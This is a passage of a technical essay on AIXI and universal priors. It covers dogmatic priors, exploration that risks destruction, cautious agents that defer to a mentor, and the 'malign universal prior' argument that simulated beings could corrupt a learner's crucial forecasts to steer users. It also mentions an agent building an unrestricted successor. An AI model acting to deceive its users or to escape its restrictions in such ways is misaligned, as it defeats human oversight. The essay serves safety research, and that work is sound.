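Tracking past performance also doesn't protect against a bad prior the first time it matters. After a million ones, the rigged learner that predicts a zero next has a record about 5 bits better than the ordinary learner's. A Bayesian mixture that started with equal weights on the two would give the rigged learner about 32 times as much weight, so it would forecast a zero with a probability of about 97%.

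A learner can also be slow to abandon a system with a good record. Suppose that over 1,000 patients system A loses 100 points and system B loses 300. Then the drug's formula changes, after which A is always wrong and B is always right. A learner with attractivity weights keeps following A until its own total loss exceeds B's, which takes about 200 more patients. The bound still holds, because over all 1,200 patients A and B have each lost 300 points and the learner hardly more. The guarantee compares the learner with the best single system over the whole period, but the hospital would want a comparison with using A before the change and B after it. The extension to sequences of methods covers that comparison, but it requires a learner designed for the purpose, and the bound weakens as the number of permitted switches grows.

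A hospital that picked A after the first 1,000 patients and stopped running B would do worse than either kind of learner. It could see from its records that A was failing, but it would have no forecasts from B to use instead.

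## Checking the guarantee for an agent that acts

A forecaster who predicts sun and then sees rain can work out how every rival forecast would have scored. The regret bounds depend on this, because they compare the learner with each competitor on the same data. But an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If it takes one road, it never finds out what was on the other, so it can't score the policies it didn't follow.

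*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example in which an agent that acts can make far more mistakes than a predictor. The agent faces something like a combination lock with about a million codes (2<sup>20</sup>), one of which gives a reward whenever the agent enters it. Suppose a program of about 20 bits can describe the lock. A predictor that uses Solomonoff's mixture and is shown the right code after each forecast would give that code a probability of ½ or less at most about 20 times. An agent that learns only that its code was wrong has to try the codes one by one, and the right one may come last, so the best possible limit on its mistakes is about a million. For a program of ℓ bits, the limit rises from ℓ for the predictor to roughly 2<sup>ℓ</sup> for the agent.

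Sometimes there is no limit at all. Suppose one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0 at every later step, and nothing indicates beforehand which is which. Whichever action the agent chooses, it is the wrong one in some computable world. In that world the agent is then in a *trap*, a situation it cannot leave, so nothing it learns afterwards can help. Therefore, no policy can come close to the best possible result in every computable world.

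### AIXI and the claims made for it

Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a version of Solomonoff induction that acts. At each step *t*, an agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward *r<sub>t</sub>* between 0 and 1. The record of all this so far is the history *h*. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action for every history, and an *environment* ν gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after every history and action. The value of a policy is the average reward it can expect from now on:

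$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k .$$

Here γ<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight the agent gives to the reward at step *k*, and dividing by Γ<sub>*t*</sub> keeps the value between 0 and 1. If each step gets 1% less weight than the one before, 99% of the weight falls on the next 459 steps, a span called the agent's *effective horizon*.

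AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it uses a universal mixture ξ of all the environments that a program can approximate from below, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It follows a policy with the highest value in ξ.

Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, whose abstract calls it "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states its main claim as "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal". The hope was that, as ξ converged on the true environment, AIXI would eventually act like an agent that had known the environment from the start. The same work concedes that convergence of the forecasts doesn't establish this, and that no acting agent can have a bound like the ones for prediction. It also treats the dependence on the reference machine as slight.

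In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved two optimality results for AIXI. The first is that no other policy has a higher average value across environments when the prior supplies the weights. This is true by definition, because AIXI is the policy that maximises that average. The second is that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This follows from the first result, because such a policy would have a higher average than AIXI.

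*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still defines AIXI's optimality by its average reward across environments, weighted by a prior, and makes clear that AIXI need not earn the highest reward in every environment. But the user's agent will act in only one environment, so a high average is reassuring only if the prior that sets the weights is trustworthy.

### A prior under which nothing matters

In their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter tested how badly AIXI can behave if somebody chooses the prior carelessly or maliciously. In one example, an agent lives for *m* steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. They modify an ordinary universal machine so that it first reads *m* extra random bits. At each step, the modified machine flips the agent's action if the matching bit is 1, then passes the result to the program that simulates the environment.

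That program receives a sequence of fair coin tosses whatever the agent does. Each sequence of rewards therefore has the same probability under every policy, so all policies have the same value. Under this *indifference prior*, AIXI is optimal whatever it does. The theorem that AIXI is optimal still holds, but it gives no reason to choose one action over another.

Like the bit-flipping machine, this one is easy to recognise as odd, because it needs *m* extra bits to run any program of the ordinary machine. The effect also disappears if the agent lives longer than the *m* steps the machine was built for.

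### A prior that enforces any policy

Leike and Hutter's other example is harder to dismiss. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish. Let ρ be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ρ pays a reward of 0 from that step on, forever. A program can approximate ξ from below and can calculate what π would do, so ρ is one of the environments AIXI considers. By the mixing lemma,

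$$\xi'=0.99\,\rho+0.01\,\xi$$

is then a universal mixture as well. (These are the weights in Leike's thesis, with ε = 0.01. The 2015 paper uses ½ and ε/2, which lead to almost the same beliefs.)

Suppose the agent has followed π so far. ρ and ξ have assigned the same probability to everything it has seen, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, and the agent still assigns probability 0.99 to ρ, the punishing environment. If it keeps following π, its expected value is *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>ξ</sub>(*h*) under both ρ and ξ. If it deviates, its value is 0 under ρ and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value under the mixture is at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. As long as *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>ξ</sub>(*h*) is above 0.01, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. The agent takes it, the weights stay the same, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

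Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. The argument works for any ε above zero, so the expected reward has to fall almost to nothing before the agent tries something else. So for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI earn nearly the same as that policy in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the policy doesn't have to be computable.

Checking the agent's forecasts would not reveal the problem. While the agent follows π, ξ′ gives every history the same probability as ξ, so it loses no extra bits. On other histories it loses at most log<sub>2</sub> 100, or about 6.6 bits. The machine that defines ξ′ can run any program of the ordinary machine with only 7 extra bits, because a codeword of that length needs a weight of 2<sup>−7</sup>, or about 0.008, which fits within the available 0.01.

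The ten-ones machine had a similar flaw, but a single observation corrected it. One departure from π would correct the dogmatic agent too, since any reward above 0 would rule out ρ, but the agent never departs. The prediction theorem limits how much the learner can lose before the data correct it, but here the agent's choices determine which data it gets.

### Staying with the worse arm

The simplest setting where this matters is a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two slot machines. Suppose arm A pays 0.3 on every pull and arm B pays 0.9. Let π be "always pull A", and suppose the ordinary mixture's expected payoff from A never falls below 0.01. This assumption is mild because the agent soon sees A paying 0.3 every time.

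The dogmatic agent expects 0.3 from staying with A and at most 0.01 from trying B. Even if the ordinary mixture were certain that B yields 0.9, the agent would value B at only 0.009. So it pulls A forever, and after 1,000 pulls it has 300 points when it could have had 900. It would do the same if A yielded only 0.02.

This calculation contains no mistake. If pulling B ended all future rewards, the agent would be right to avoid it, and its history is exactly what it would see in that world. A person watching might object because they know that slot machines don't usually work like that, but the agent's prior doesn't include this knowledge.

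### Tests of optimality that every policy can pass

AIXI remains Pareto optimal under a dogmatic prior, since Hutter's proof holds for any prior that gives every environment in the class positive weight. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

"Always pull B" does better than "always pull A" in the bandit above, but worse in an environment that gives reward 1 forever if the first pull is A and 0 forever if it is B. A similar environment exists for any policy and any rival that acts differently after some history. It reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the first policy's and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if the policies aren't, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.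 No rival therefore does at least as well in every environment, so every policy is Pareto optimal. Hutter's 2002 paper had called Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

The weighted average does distinguish between policies. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed it in 2007 as a measure of intelligence, which they understood as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

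$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu .$$

Here *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>ν</sub> is the value of the policy before the agent has seen anything. AIXI has the highest possible score if the agent and the measure use the same weights. With different weights, its score can be almost anywhere in the possible range.

A prior can push any deterministic policy to the bottom by penalizing its first action. It gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where that action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever, and divides the remaining 0.001 among the usual environments. The policy then scores at most 0.001, and every policy that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999. Even AIXI can score this low if its own prior came from another machine. A prior can also push any computable policy to the top. Under the dogmatic prior for that policy, the highest-scoring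 agent imitates it, so the policy's own score is within any chosen margin of the maximum. A policy of doing nothing can therefore rank as almost the most intelligent.

Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, which *From AGI to ASI* calls "the big crux". But even a computer that could calculate both would need to be given the weights, and the ranking would still depend on them.

### What AIXI does learn

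Once we fix a policy, the agent and its environment together produce a sequence of actions, observations and rewards, and the agent is an ordinary forecaster of that sequence. If the true environment μ has positive weight, dominance holds, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. It follows that, with probability 1,

$$V^\pi_\xi(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h)\;\to\;0$$

along the histories that π produces in μ. This is *on-policy convergence*, which Meulemans and colleagues also derive from the merging of opinions. The agent learns the true value of what it is doing. The dogmatic agent, for example, correctly comes to expect 0.3 from pulling A forever. The theorem doesn't cover the value of actions it never takes, so its estimate for B can stay wrong.

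Leike considers a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets every third bit right. The policy earns 1/3 on average, well above 0.01, so a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following it indefinitely. AIXI then does worse than guessing by coin toss. With a horizon of one step, however, AIXI cares only about the next reward and succeeds at sequence prediction.

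On-policy convergence helps to explain the difference. Suppose the sequence is computable and the one-step agent makes mistakes forever. Each mistake earns a reward of 0, so the agent eventually expects almost no reward from the bits it is about to get wrong. But it always values the other bit at least as highly as the weight of the true environment, which never falls below its starting value because that environment is deterministic. The agent would therefore switch to the other bit, so it can make only finitely many mistakes. With a longer horizon, the rewards that π earns at other steps make up for its mistakes, so the agent keeps making them.

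Even this success comes with a much weaker bound than a forecaster has. For prediction tasks that reach the agent as rewards, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a bound of about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> mistakes, where ℓ is the length in bits of the program for the sequence. For a 20-bit program, that means at most about a million mistakes, compared with 20 for a forecaster.

### Worlds without traps

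Hutter's 2002 paper also contains a guarantee about the environment the agent is actually in. Suppose we restrict the mixture to a class of environments in which some single policy eventually earns close to the best possible average reward, whichever member of the class is the true one. Then the policy that is optimal for the mixture does so too. The proof compares shortfalls, where a shortfall is how far a policy's average reward falls below the best possible one. If the other policy's shortfall, averaged over the class with the prior's weights, is Δ, then the Bayesian agent's shortfall in environment ν is at most

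$$\frac{\Delta}{w(\nu)}.$$

A forecaster's regret bound contains the logarithm of 1/*w*(ν), but this bound contains 1/*w*(ν) itself. The shortfall can never exceed 1, so if ν has a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, the bound guarantees nothing until Δ is below about one in a million. Δ goes to zero as the agent's lifetime grows, so the guarantee eventually takes effect, but possibly very late.

The class of all computable environments doesn't meet the condition because it contains traps, but the class of *ergodic Markov decision processes* does. In a Markov decision process, the next observation and reward depend only on the current observation and action. The process is ergodic if the agent is sure to eventually reach every state from every other state, whatever policy it follows, so no mistake is permanent. A bandit is an example with a single state.

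The guarantee also requires the agent to look further ahead as time goes on. Suppose an agent knows that A yields 0.3, and believes there is a 1% chance that B yields 0.9 on every pull and a 99% chance that it always yields nothing. The agent adds up the rewards from the next *N* pulls. If B yields nothing, trying it once loses 0.3, so the expected loss is 0.297. If B yields 0.9, the agent gains 0.6 on each of the *N* pulls, so the expected gain is 0.006*N*. Trying B is worthwhile only if *N* is at least 50. An agent that always looks 49 pulls ahead never finds out about B, but one whose horizon keeps growing eventually tries it.

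A longer horizon never makes the dogmatic agent try B, because for every *N* it expects at most 0.01*N* from trying B and 0.3*N* from staying. Leike stresses that the guarantee is for an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic environments. A world without traps isn't enough if the agent still gives weight to worlds that have them. Anyone relying on the guarantee must therefore know beforehand that no mistake will be permanent, and must build this knowledge into the prior.

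### Failing under every prior

The dogmatic prior takes some effort to construct, but Laurent Orseau proved in papers from 2010 and 2013 that, whatever universal prior AIXI has, it fails to learn the best policy in some computable environments. Leike gives a version of the proof.

Suppose an agent has a job that pays ½ at every step. It can leave to search for something better, but searching pays nothing, takes up almost all of the agent's effective horizon, and leads back to the same job. If the agent searched infinitely often, its estimate of the value of searching would converge to the true value, which is close to 0, by on-policy convergence. But the agent can always keep the job, and it must value doing so at no less than ½ times the weight it gives the true environment. That weight never falls below its starting value. Since the agent chooses whatever it values most, it must eventually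 stop searching permanently.

A second environment is identical up to that moment, but from then on it gives a reward of 1 forever to any agent that searches. The agent has the same history in both environments, so it doesn't search in the second one either, and it keeps earning ½ forever when it could earn 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent settles for a strategy when it no longer expects further exploration to gain more reward than it loses.

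As with Putnam's argument against computable predictors, the environment that defeats the agent depends on the agent's prior. The proof rules out the original hope that AIXI would converge on the best behavior in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. It doesn't show that AIXI would fail in a world we are likely to encounter. Making the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior can help, but it also has drawbacks.

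### Are the bad priors unnatural?

Leike and Hutter agree that anyone would regard the machines in their examples as unnatural. A defender of AIXI could accept all their theorems and reply that nobody would build an agent on such a machine. That reply is plausible for deliberately rigged machines, but a guarantee also requires a definition of "natural" that excludes the bad machines and a proof that AIXI does well on the rest.

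Requiring short translators to and from a familiar machine doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior when the enforced policy is simple, such as "always pull A". Leike's thesis adds a case that no test of a machine's outputs could exclude. It concerns AIXI*tl*, a computable variant of AIXI that follows a policy only if it can prove that the policy's estimates of future reward are not too high. Leike alters the reference machine so that it spends some time searching for a contradiction in arithmetic before it runs a program. If it found one, it would output an impossibly high estimate. If arithmetic is consistent, it never finds one, so its outputs are identical to the original machine's. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXI*tl* can't verify any policy and never acts.

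A definition of naturalness would also have to be extremely precise. In the bandit, suppose the agent is sure that B yields 0.9 unless it is a trap. It then tries B only if its probability for the trap is below two thirds, or odds of less than 2 to 1. In a prior based on program length, odds of 2 to 1 correspond to a difference of one bit. Changing the reference machine can shift program lengths by thousands of bits. This hardly matters over a long run of predictions, but in the bandit the data never change the odds, so a one-bit difference can permanently determine what the agent does.

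Young points out that if some class of universal machines has desirable properties for induction, that class can't allow arbitrary weights. But for an agent, excluding priors that give traps too much weight isn't enough. Real environments contain cliffs and poisons, and an agent whose prior gives traps too little weight will walk into one, after which no theorem about learning can help it. The defender therefore needs weights that are about right for the world where the agent will act. Leike concludes that, until someone finds new arguments, AIXI is only a "relative" theory of intelligence, because what counts as optimal depends on the prior.

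## Adding exploration or caution, and what each costs

One way to keep an agent like AIXI from settling for a poor strategy is to make it explore more than is optimal under its prior, so that evidence eventually corrects a bad prior. The opposite approach is to make the agent avoid anything new and leave exploration to someone who knows which actions are safe.

### Optimal in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards of success that don't mention a prior. Let *V*\*<sub>μ</sub>(*h*) be the highest value that any policy could have in the true environment μ after the history *h*. The agent's gap after *t* steps is

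$$V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t),$$

where *h<sub>t</sub>* is the history that its own policy π has produced. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if the gap goes to zero in every one of them. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far goes to zero. The weak form allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they take up a vanishing share of the time.

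Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy achieves strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments. Suppose the action "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of downs, where a long run covers a quarter of the weight the agent gives to future rewards. Let *T* be a time after which it makes no more of them. A second environment is identical until *T*, but after *T* a long run of downs unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes such a run, so its value stays at ½ or less when it could be at least ¾. The argument resembles Orseau's proof about AIXI, but it isn't limited to Bayesian agents.

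Leike points out that the proof assumes a policy without randomness. Its second environment is defined using a fixed *T*, and an agent that tosses coins to decide when to explore has no such *T*. If the agent explores at step *t* with probability 1/*t*, it explores only about 14 times on average in the first million steps but never stops for good. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used random exploration to design Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, provided that it doesn't become more far-sighted over time.

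### When to explore, and for how long

The agents that succeed in general environments base their exploration on what they still don't know. A fixed schedule isn't enough. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent on the 1/*t* schedule will, on average, explore at only one of them.

BayesExp, which Lattimore proposed in 2013, calculates how much it expects to learn from a plan chosen purely for learning, measured by how far its weights would move. If the result is above a threshold, which slowly falls to zero, it follows that plan for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step of the policy it currently believes is best. Each burst of exploration must last a whole horizon because a shorter one would miss rewards that take that long to unlock. BayesExp achieves weak asymptotic optimality if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. If the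 horizon grows in proportion to age, each burst takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far, and even weak asymptotic optimality can become impossible.

Thompson sampling is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for an effective horizon as if it were the true one, and then draws again. When it draws an environment that predicts too much reward, the actual rewards fall short and that environment loses weight. The true environment's weight never falls to zero, so the agent also keeps drawing it and following its best policy, which earns more than the overly pessimistic environments predict. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero.

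The earlier bandit agent, which gave arm B a 1% chance of being better and looked 49 pulls ahead, never tried B. With Thompson sampling, it would draw a hypothesis every 49 pulls and get the one favoring B once in every 100 draws on average, so it would try B after about 4,900 pulls. If that hypothesis had a weight of one in a billion, the wait would be about 49 billion pulls. The agent would eventually try B even with a bad prior, but how long it took would still depend on the prior.

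Exploration also reduces reward when the prior is good. Leike describes a bandit in which one arm is known to give almost the maximum reward and exactly one of the others gives the maximum. Suppose the known arm gives 0.99, one of 1,000 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, an agent that stays with the known arm loses 10 points compared with the best arm. Thompson sampling, if it draws a new sample from its posterior after each pull, tries about half of the other arms before finding the best one and loses about 500 points.

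Leike proves that if the environment is *recoverable*, and under some conditions on discounting, asymptotic optimality of this kind also makes the average regret per step go to zero. In a recoverable environment, once enough time has passed, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can switch to the best policy and lose almost nothing from then on. Environments with traps don't meet this condition.

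### Agents that must try everything

The gap compares the agent with the best policy *from its current position*. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent can enter a "hell" it can't escape and count as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there.

Suppose an agent has two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of ½ each time, and "jump" leads to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that stays 1,000 times and then jumps has a total reward of 500 after a million steps, when it could have had 500,000. Yet after the jump, the gap between its future reward and the best it can still achieve is zero, because every later reward is 0 whatever it does.

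An agent that never jumps would not be asymptotically optimal in a second environment, where staying also gives a reward of ½ but jumping gives 1 forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart until it jumps, so if it has any chance of staying forever in the first, it has the same chance of doing so in the second, where it would permanently fall ½ short of the optimal reward. To be asymptotically optimal in both, it must therefore jump with probability 1, including in the environment where jumping is fatal.

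Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove this in general in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, and that its value in the true environment doesn't approach 1, the maximum. The second assumption, which they call the No Heaven Assumption, rules out an agent that gets nearly perfect rewards forever and so has nothing better to look for. Under these assumptions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

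An event stays accessible if a situation that a program can detect keeps recurring, and some computable plan of fixed length, started in that situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The proof shows that the agent tries every such plan infinitely often. If it stopped trying a plan after some number of tries, it would fail in a computable environment that matches the true one until the next try and then gives a reward of 1 forever. If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7%, and that chance approaches zero as the tries continue.

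The agent can survive only if destruction becomes inaccessible to it, a condition Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They compare this to a psychiatric hospital keeping pens away from patients, because removing the means of self-harm also removes other abilities. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents if the dangerous situation takes up a lasting share of the agent's time. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even without the No Heaven Assumption.

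The theorem doesn't specify when destruction comes, and an agent that jumps after a trillion years harms none of its present users. But waiting that long also delays its discovery of harmless opportunities, because its guarantee provides no way to tell them from dangerous ones beforehand. Designers could sensibly exclude the environment where jumping yields a reward of 1 forever, but they would again be relying on a prior, because someone would have to know which possibilities to exclude. Cohen and colleagues therefore think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. As a child, one of them wondered whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, and was bothered that he could never safely test this.

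### Pessimism with a mentor

The same paper describes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human operator. Mentee learns to do at least as well as the mentor. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds caution about the agent's own actions.

Their agent ranks environments by current weight and takes them from the top until they cover a fraction β of the total weight. It then chooses the policy whose value is highest in the worst of these environments. With β = 0.95, it ignores only the least likely environments, which together hold at most 5% of the weight. In the example above, it never jumps while the environment where jumping is fatal remains on its list. Because this agent would explore very little by itself, it sometimes defers to the mentor. It does so when the mentor seems likely to earn more,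 and whenever every option has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's hypotheses, and that the rewards the agent actually receives stay above some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be skilled. If a mentor flips a coin between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

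Their safety theorem concerns any event *E* that a program can detect within set limits on time and memory. Designers don't need to know what *E* is. Let μ<sub>*E*</sub> be an environment that matches the true one until *E* happens and then pays 0 forever. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause *E* is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Until *E* happens, the data can't distinguish μ<sub>*E*</sub> from the truth. If μ<sub>*E*</sub> stays on the agent's list, causing *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The mentor can still cause *E*, so the user must trust the mentor not to.

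This guarantee requires the prior to give μ<sub>*E*</sub> enough weight. Cohen and Hutter write *w*(μ<sub>*E*</sub>) as *c<sub>E</sub>w*(μ), the true environment's weight times a factor that depends on the event. For an agent with β = 0.95, the bound guarantees nothing unless μ<sub>*E*</sub> has more than 5% of the weight. If the true environment has weight 2<sup>−100</sup> and *c<sub>E</sub>* is 2<sup>−20</sup>, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most about 7.5 × 10<sup>−39</sup>. The agent would then have to plan around an enormous number of unlikely disasters.

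Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while before the agent takes over, so that the true environment gains weight. This helps, but the ratio of μ<sub>*E*</sub>'s weight to the true environment's stays at *c<sub>E</sub>* until *E* happens. Even an agent nearly certain of the true environment would give μ<sub>*E*</sub> a weight of at most about one in a million, so 1 − β would still have to be below about 10<sup>−8</sup>.

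A related design leaves one set of probabilities out of the prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents that don't know whether their world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each kind of world, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigns none and prepares for the worst. In mostly risky worlds, the two behaved almost identically when the Bayesian agent correctly gave the risky kind a 99% probability. Another condition wrongly set that probability to 1%. This error can't mislead the infra-Bayesian agent, which doesn't use that probability, but it still relies on an ordinary prior for the payoffs within each kind of world.

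### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an ordinary Bayesian agent cautious by giving it a prior that allows rewards as low as −*L*, for some large *L*, even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it has little to gain from a novel action and much to lose. If its best available value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random to explore, less and less often over time.

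The safety proof relies on the breadth of the universal prior. For every hypothesis that fits the data and every short description of an event *E*, the prior includes a variant in which the reward is −*L* forever once *E* happens. Suppose these variants together have probability at least one in a thousand just after *E* first occurs, and *L* is 2,000. The agent's value is then at most 1 − 2,001/1,000, which is below −1. The agent acts only when it has an option worth more than −1, so it never chooses the action that completes *E*.

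Every hypothesis has such a variant, with the same share of its weight, so the true environment's weight drops out of the calculation. The agent never causes *E* before a mentor does if

$$L\;\ge\;2^{K(E)+C},$$

where *K*(*E*) is the length of the shortest program that recognises *E* and *C* depends on the reference machine. Ebtekar and Cohen's other guarantees still depend on the true environment's weight. The table assumes one mentor, a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup> for the true environment, *L* = 1,024, and an agent that gives each step 1% less weight than the one before (γ = 0.99).

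| What the theorem limits | Limit | In this example | Depends on the true environment's weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of steps on which low value triggers a handover | *L*/(1 − γ) × ln(1/*w*(μ)) | About 7.1 million | Yes |
| Expected total of squared shortfalls against the mentor over *T* steps | Mainly 4(*L* + 2)² *T*<sup>2/3</sup> ln(1/*w*(μ)) | Says nothing until *T* is about 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
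| Events that the agent causes before a mentor does | None, if *L* is large enough | None for which *K*(*E*) + *C* is at most 10 bits | No |

At a billion steps a second, 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> steps take over 800 million years. The agent may match its mentor much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Each extra bit in *K*(*E*) + *C* doubles the *L* required and multiplies this wait by about 64. The random handovers also become rarer only slowly. On the theorem's schedule, the mentor is in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

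The safety guarantee therefore requires enough prior weight on the possibility that *E* is disastrous, but not much on the truth. Whether the weight is enough depends on the reference machine. If a different machine adds 20 bits to *K*(*E*) + *C*, *L* must be about a million times larger, and for any *L* chosen beforehand, some universal machines make *C* too large. The guarantee still improves on the 2020 theorem, because a designer can have some idea of how long a description of a kind of catastrophe would be without knowing how complex the whole world is.

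### What the mentor has to provide

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent treats good and bad surprises alike. If no mentor can cure a certain disease, the first cure would also be unprecedented, and a large enough *L* prevents the agent from producing it. More capable mentors would help if somebody could show they were safe, even when they take over partway through something the agent has started. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Like AIXI, the agent isn't computable.

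Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, base their guarantee on a mentor rather than a prior over environments. Their learner tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. A 99.9% chance per round leaves only about 37% after 1,000 rounds, so even a small constant error rate is too high. They prove that, in general, any algorithm must either ask the mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless, the rate of asking and the shortfall in safety both go to zero.

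This guarantee requires no weight on the true environment, but someone must choose a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. In the follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when its situation is close to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise. Someone has to decide what "close" means, and that decision is an inductive bias. If the chosen measure puts an icy road close to a wet one, a car that has learned to drive in the rain won't ask for help before driving onto the ice.

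## Allowing for errors at the worst moment

A bound on total error can't protect an agent from a single disastrous mistake, though asking a mentor for help can. For a source with a 100-bit program, the expected squared errors add up to at most 34.7, and no single forecast can have a squared error above 1. A learner could therefore get its most important forecast completely wrong and still use less than 3% of the total error the bound allows.

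Suppose that forecast *t* guides a decision with stakes *h<sub>t</sub>*, and that the harm is the stakes multiplied by the squared error *e<sub>t</sub>*². Then

$$\sum_t h_t\,\mathbb{E}[e_t^2]\;\le\;34.7\times\max_t h_t .$$

If one decision has stakes of a billion and all the others have stakes of 1, this limit is 34.7 billion. But even the worst possible forecast for the big decision would do only a billion units of harm, so the limit gives that decision no protection.

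Convergence theorems do not rule out errors being more likely at important moments than at others. The same source allows an expected 3,466 forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more. If these fell at random among a billion forecasts, the chance that they included one particular crucial forecast would be about 3.5 in a million. But the researcher Paul Christiano has argued that, under a universal prior, errors may be concentrated at exactly the important moments.

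### Christiano's argument

nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, traces the argument to a 2016 blog post in which Christiano suggested that the universal prior may be "malign". The word means here that agents with aims of their own, who live inside some of the hypotheses, could control the prior's important forecasts. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a detailed version with four main premises:

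1. Short programs can describe whole universes in which reasoning beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings can work out what data a learner with a universal prior will see, and can make their own universe's program print the same data.
3. They gain by printing something different when the learner's forecast will settle a decision they care about.
4. Their program may be shorter than an honest description of our world and our place in it.

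Xu estimates the length of such programs using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each tick depending on their neighbors. The rules take 6 bytes in the most compact programming language Xu mentions and 96 in another. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads off the output to the 6-byte figure, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess. Xu's reference points are a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game, both very far from intelligent life.

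The program's output rule might be "print the state of this cell every thousand ticks". Beings who control that cell decide what the program prints. Because the universal prior doesn't penalise slow programs, the beings have time to simulate other universes, find a learner that uses such a prior, and copy its data into the cell. As long as they copy faithfully, their program fits the data and keeps its weight relative to the correct program. If the learner's users then ask it which program to write and run next, the beings could change the cell to get the users to write one that serves the beings' aims.

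A program that outputs "a million ones, then zeros" must be longer than one that outputs only ones, because it has to include the number of ones. One could object that any program that predicts correctly and then switches must likewise be longer than one that just predicts correctly. Xu replies that the beings' program contains only laws and a starting state, and that the inhabitants decide on the switch much later, so the program doesn't have to include it.

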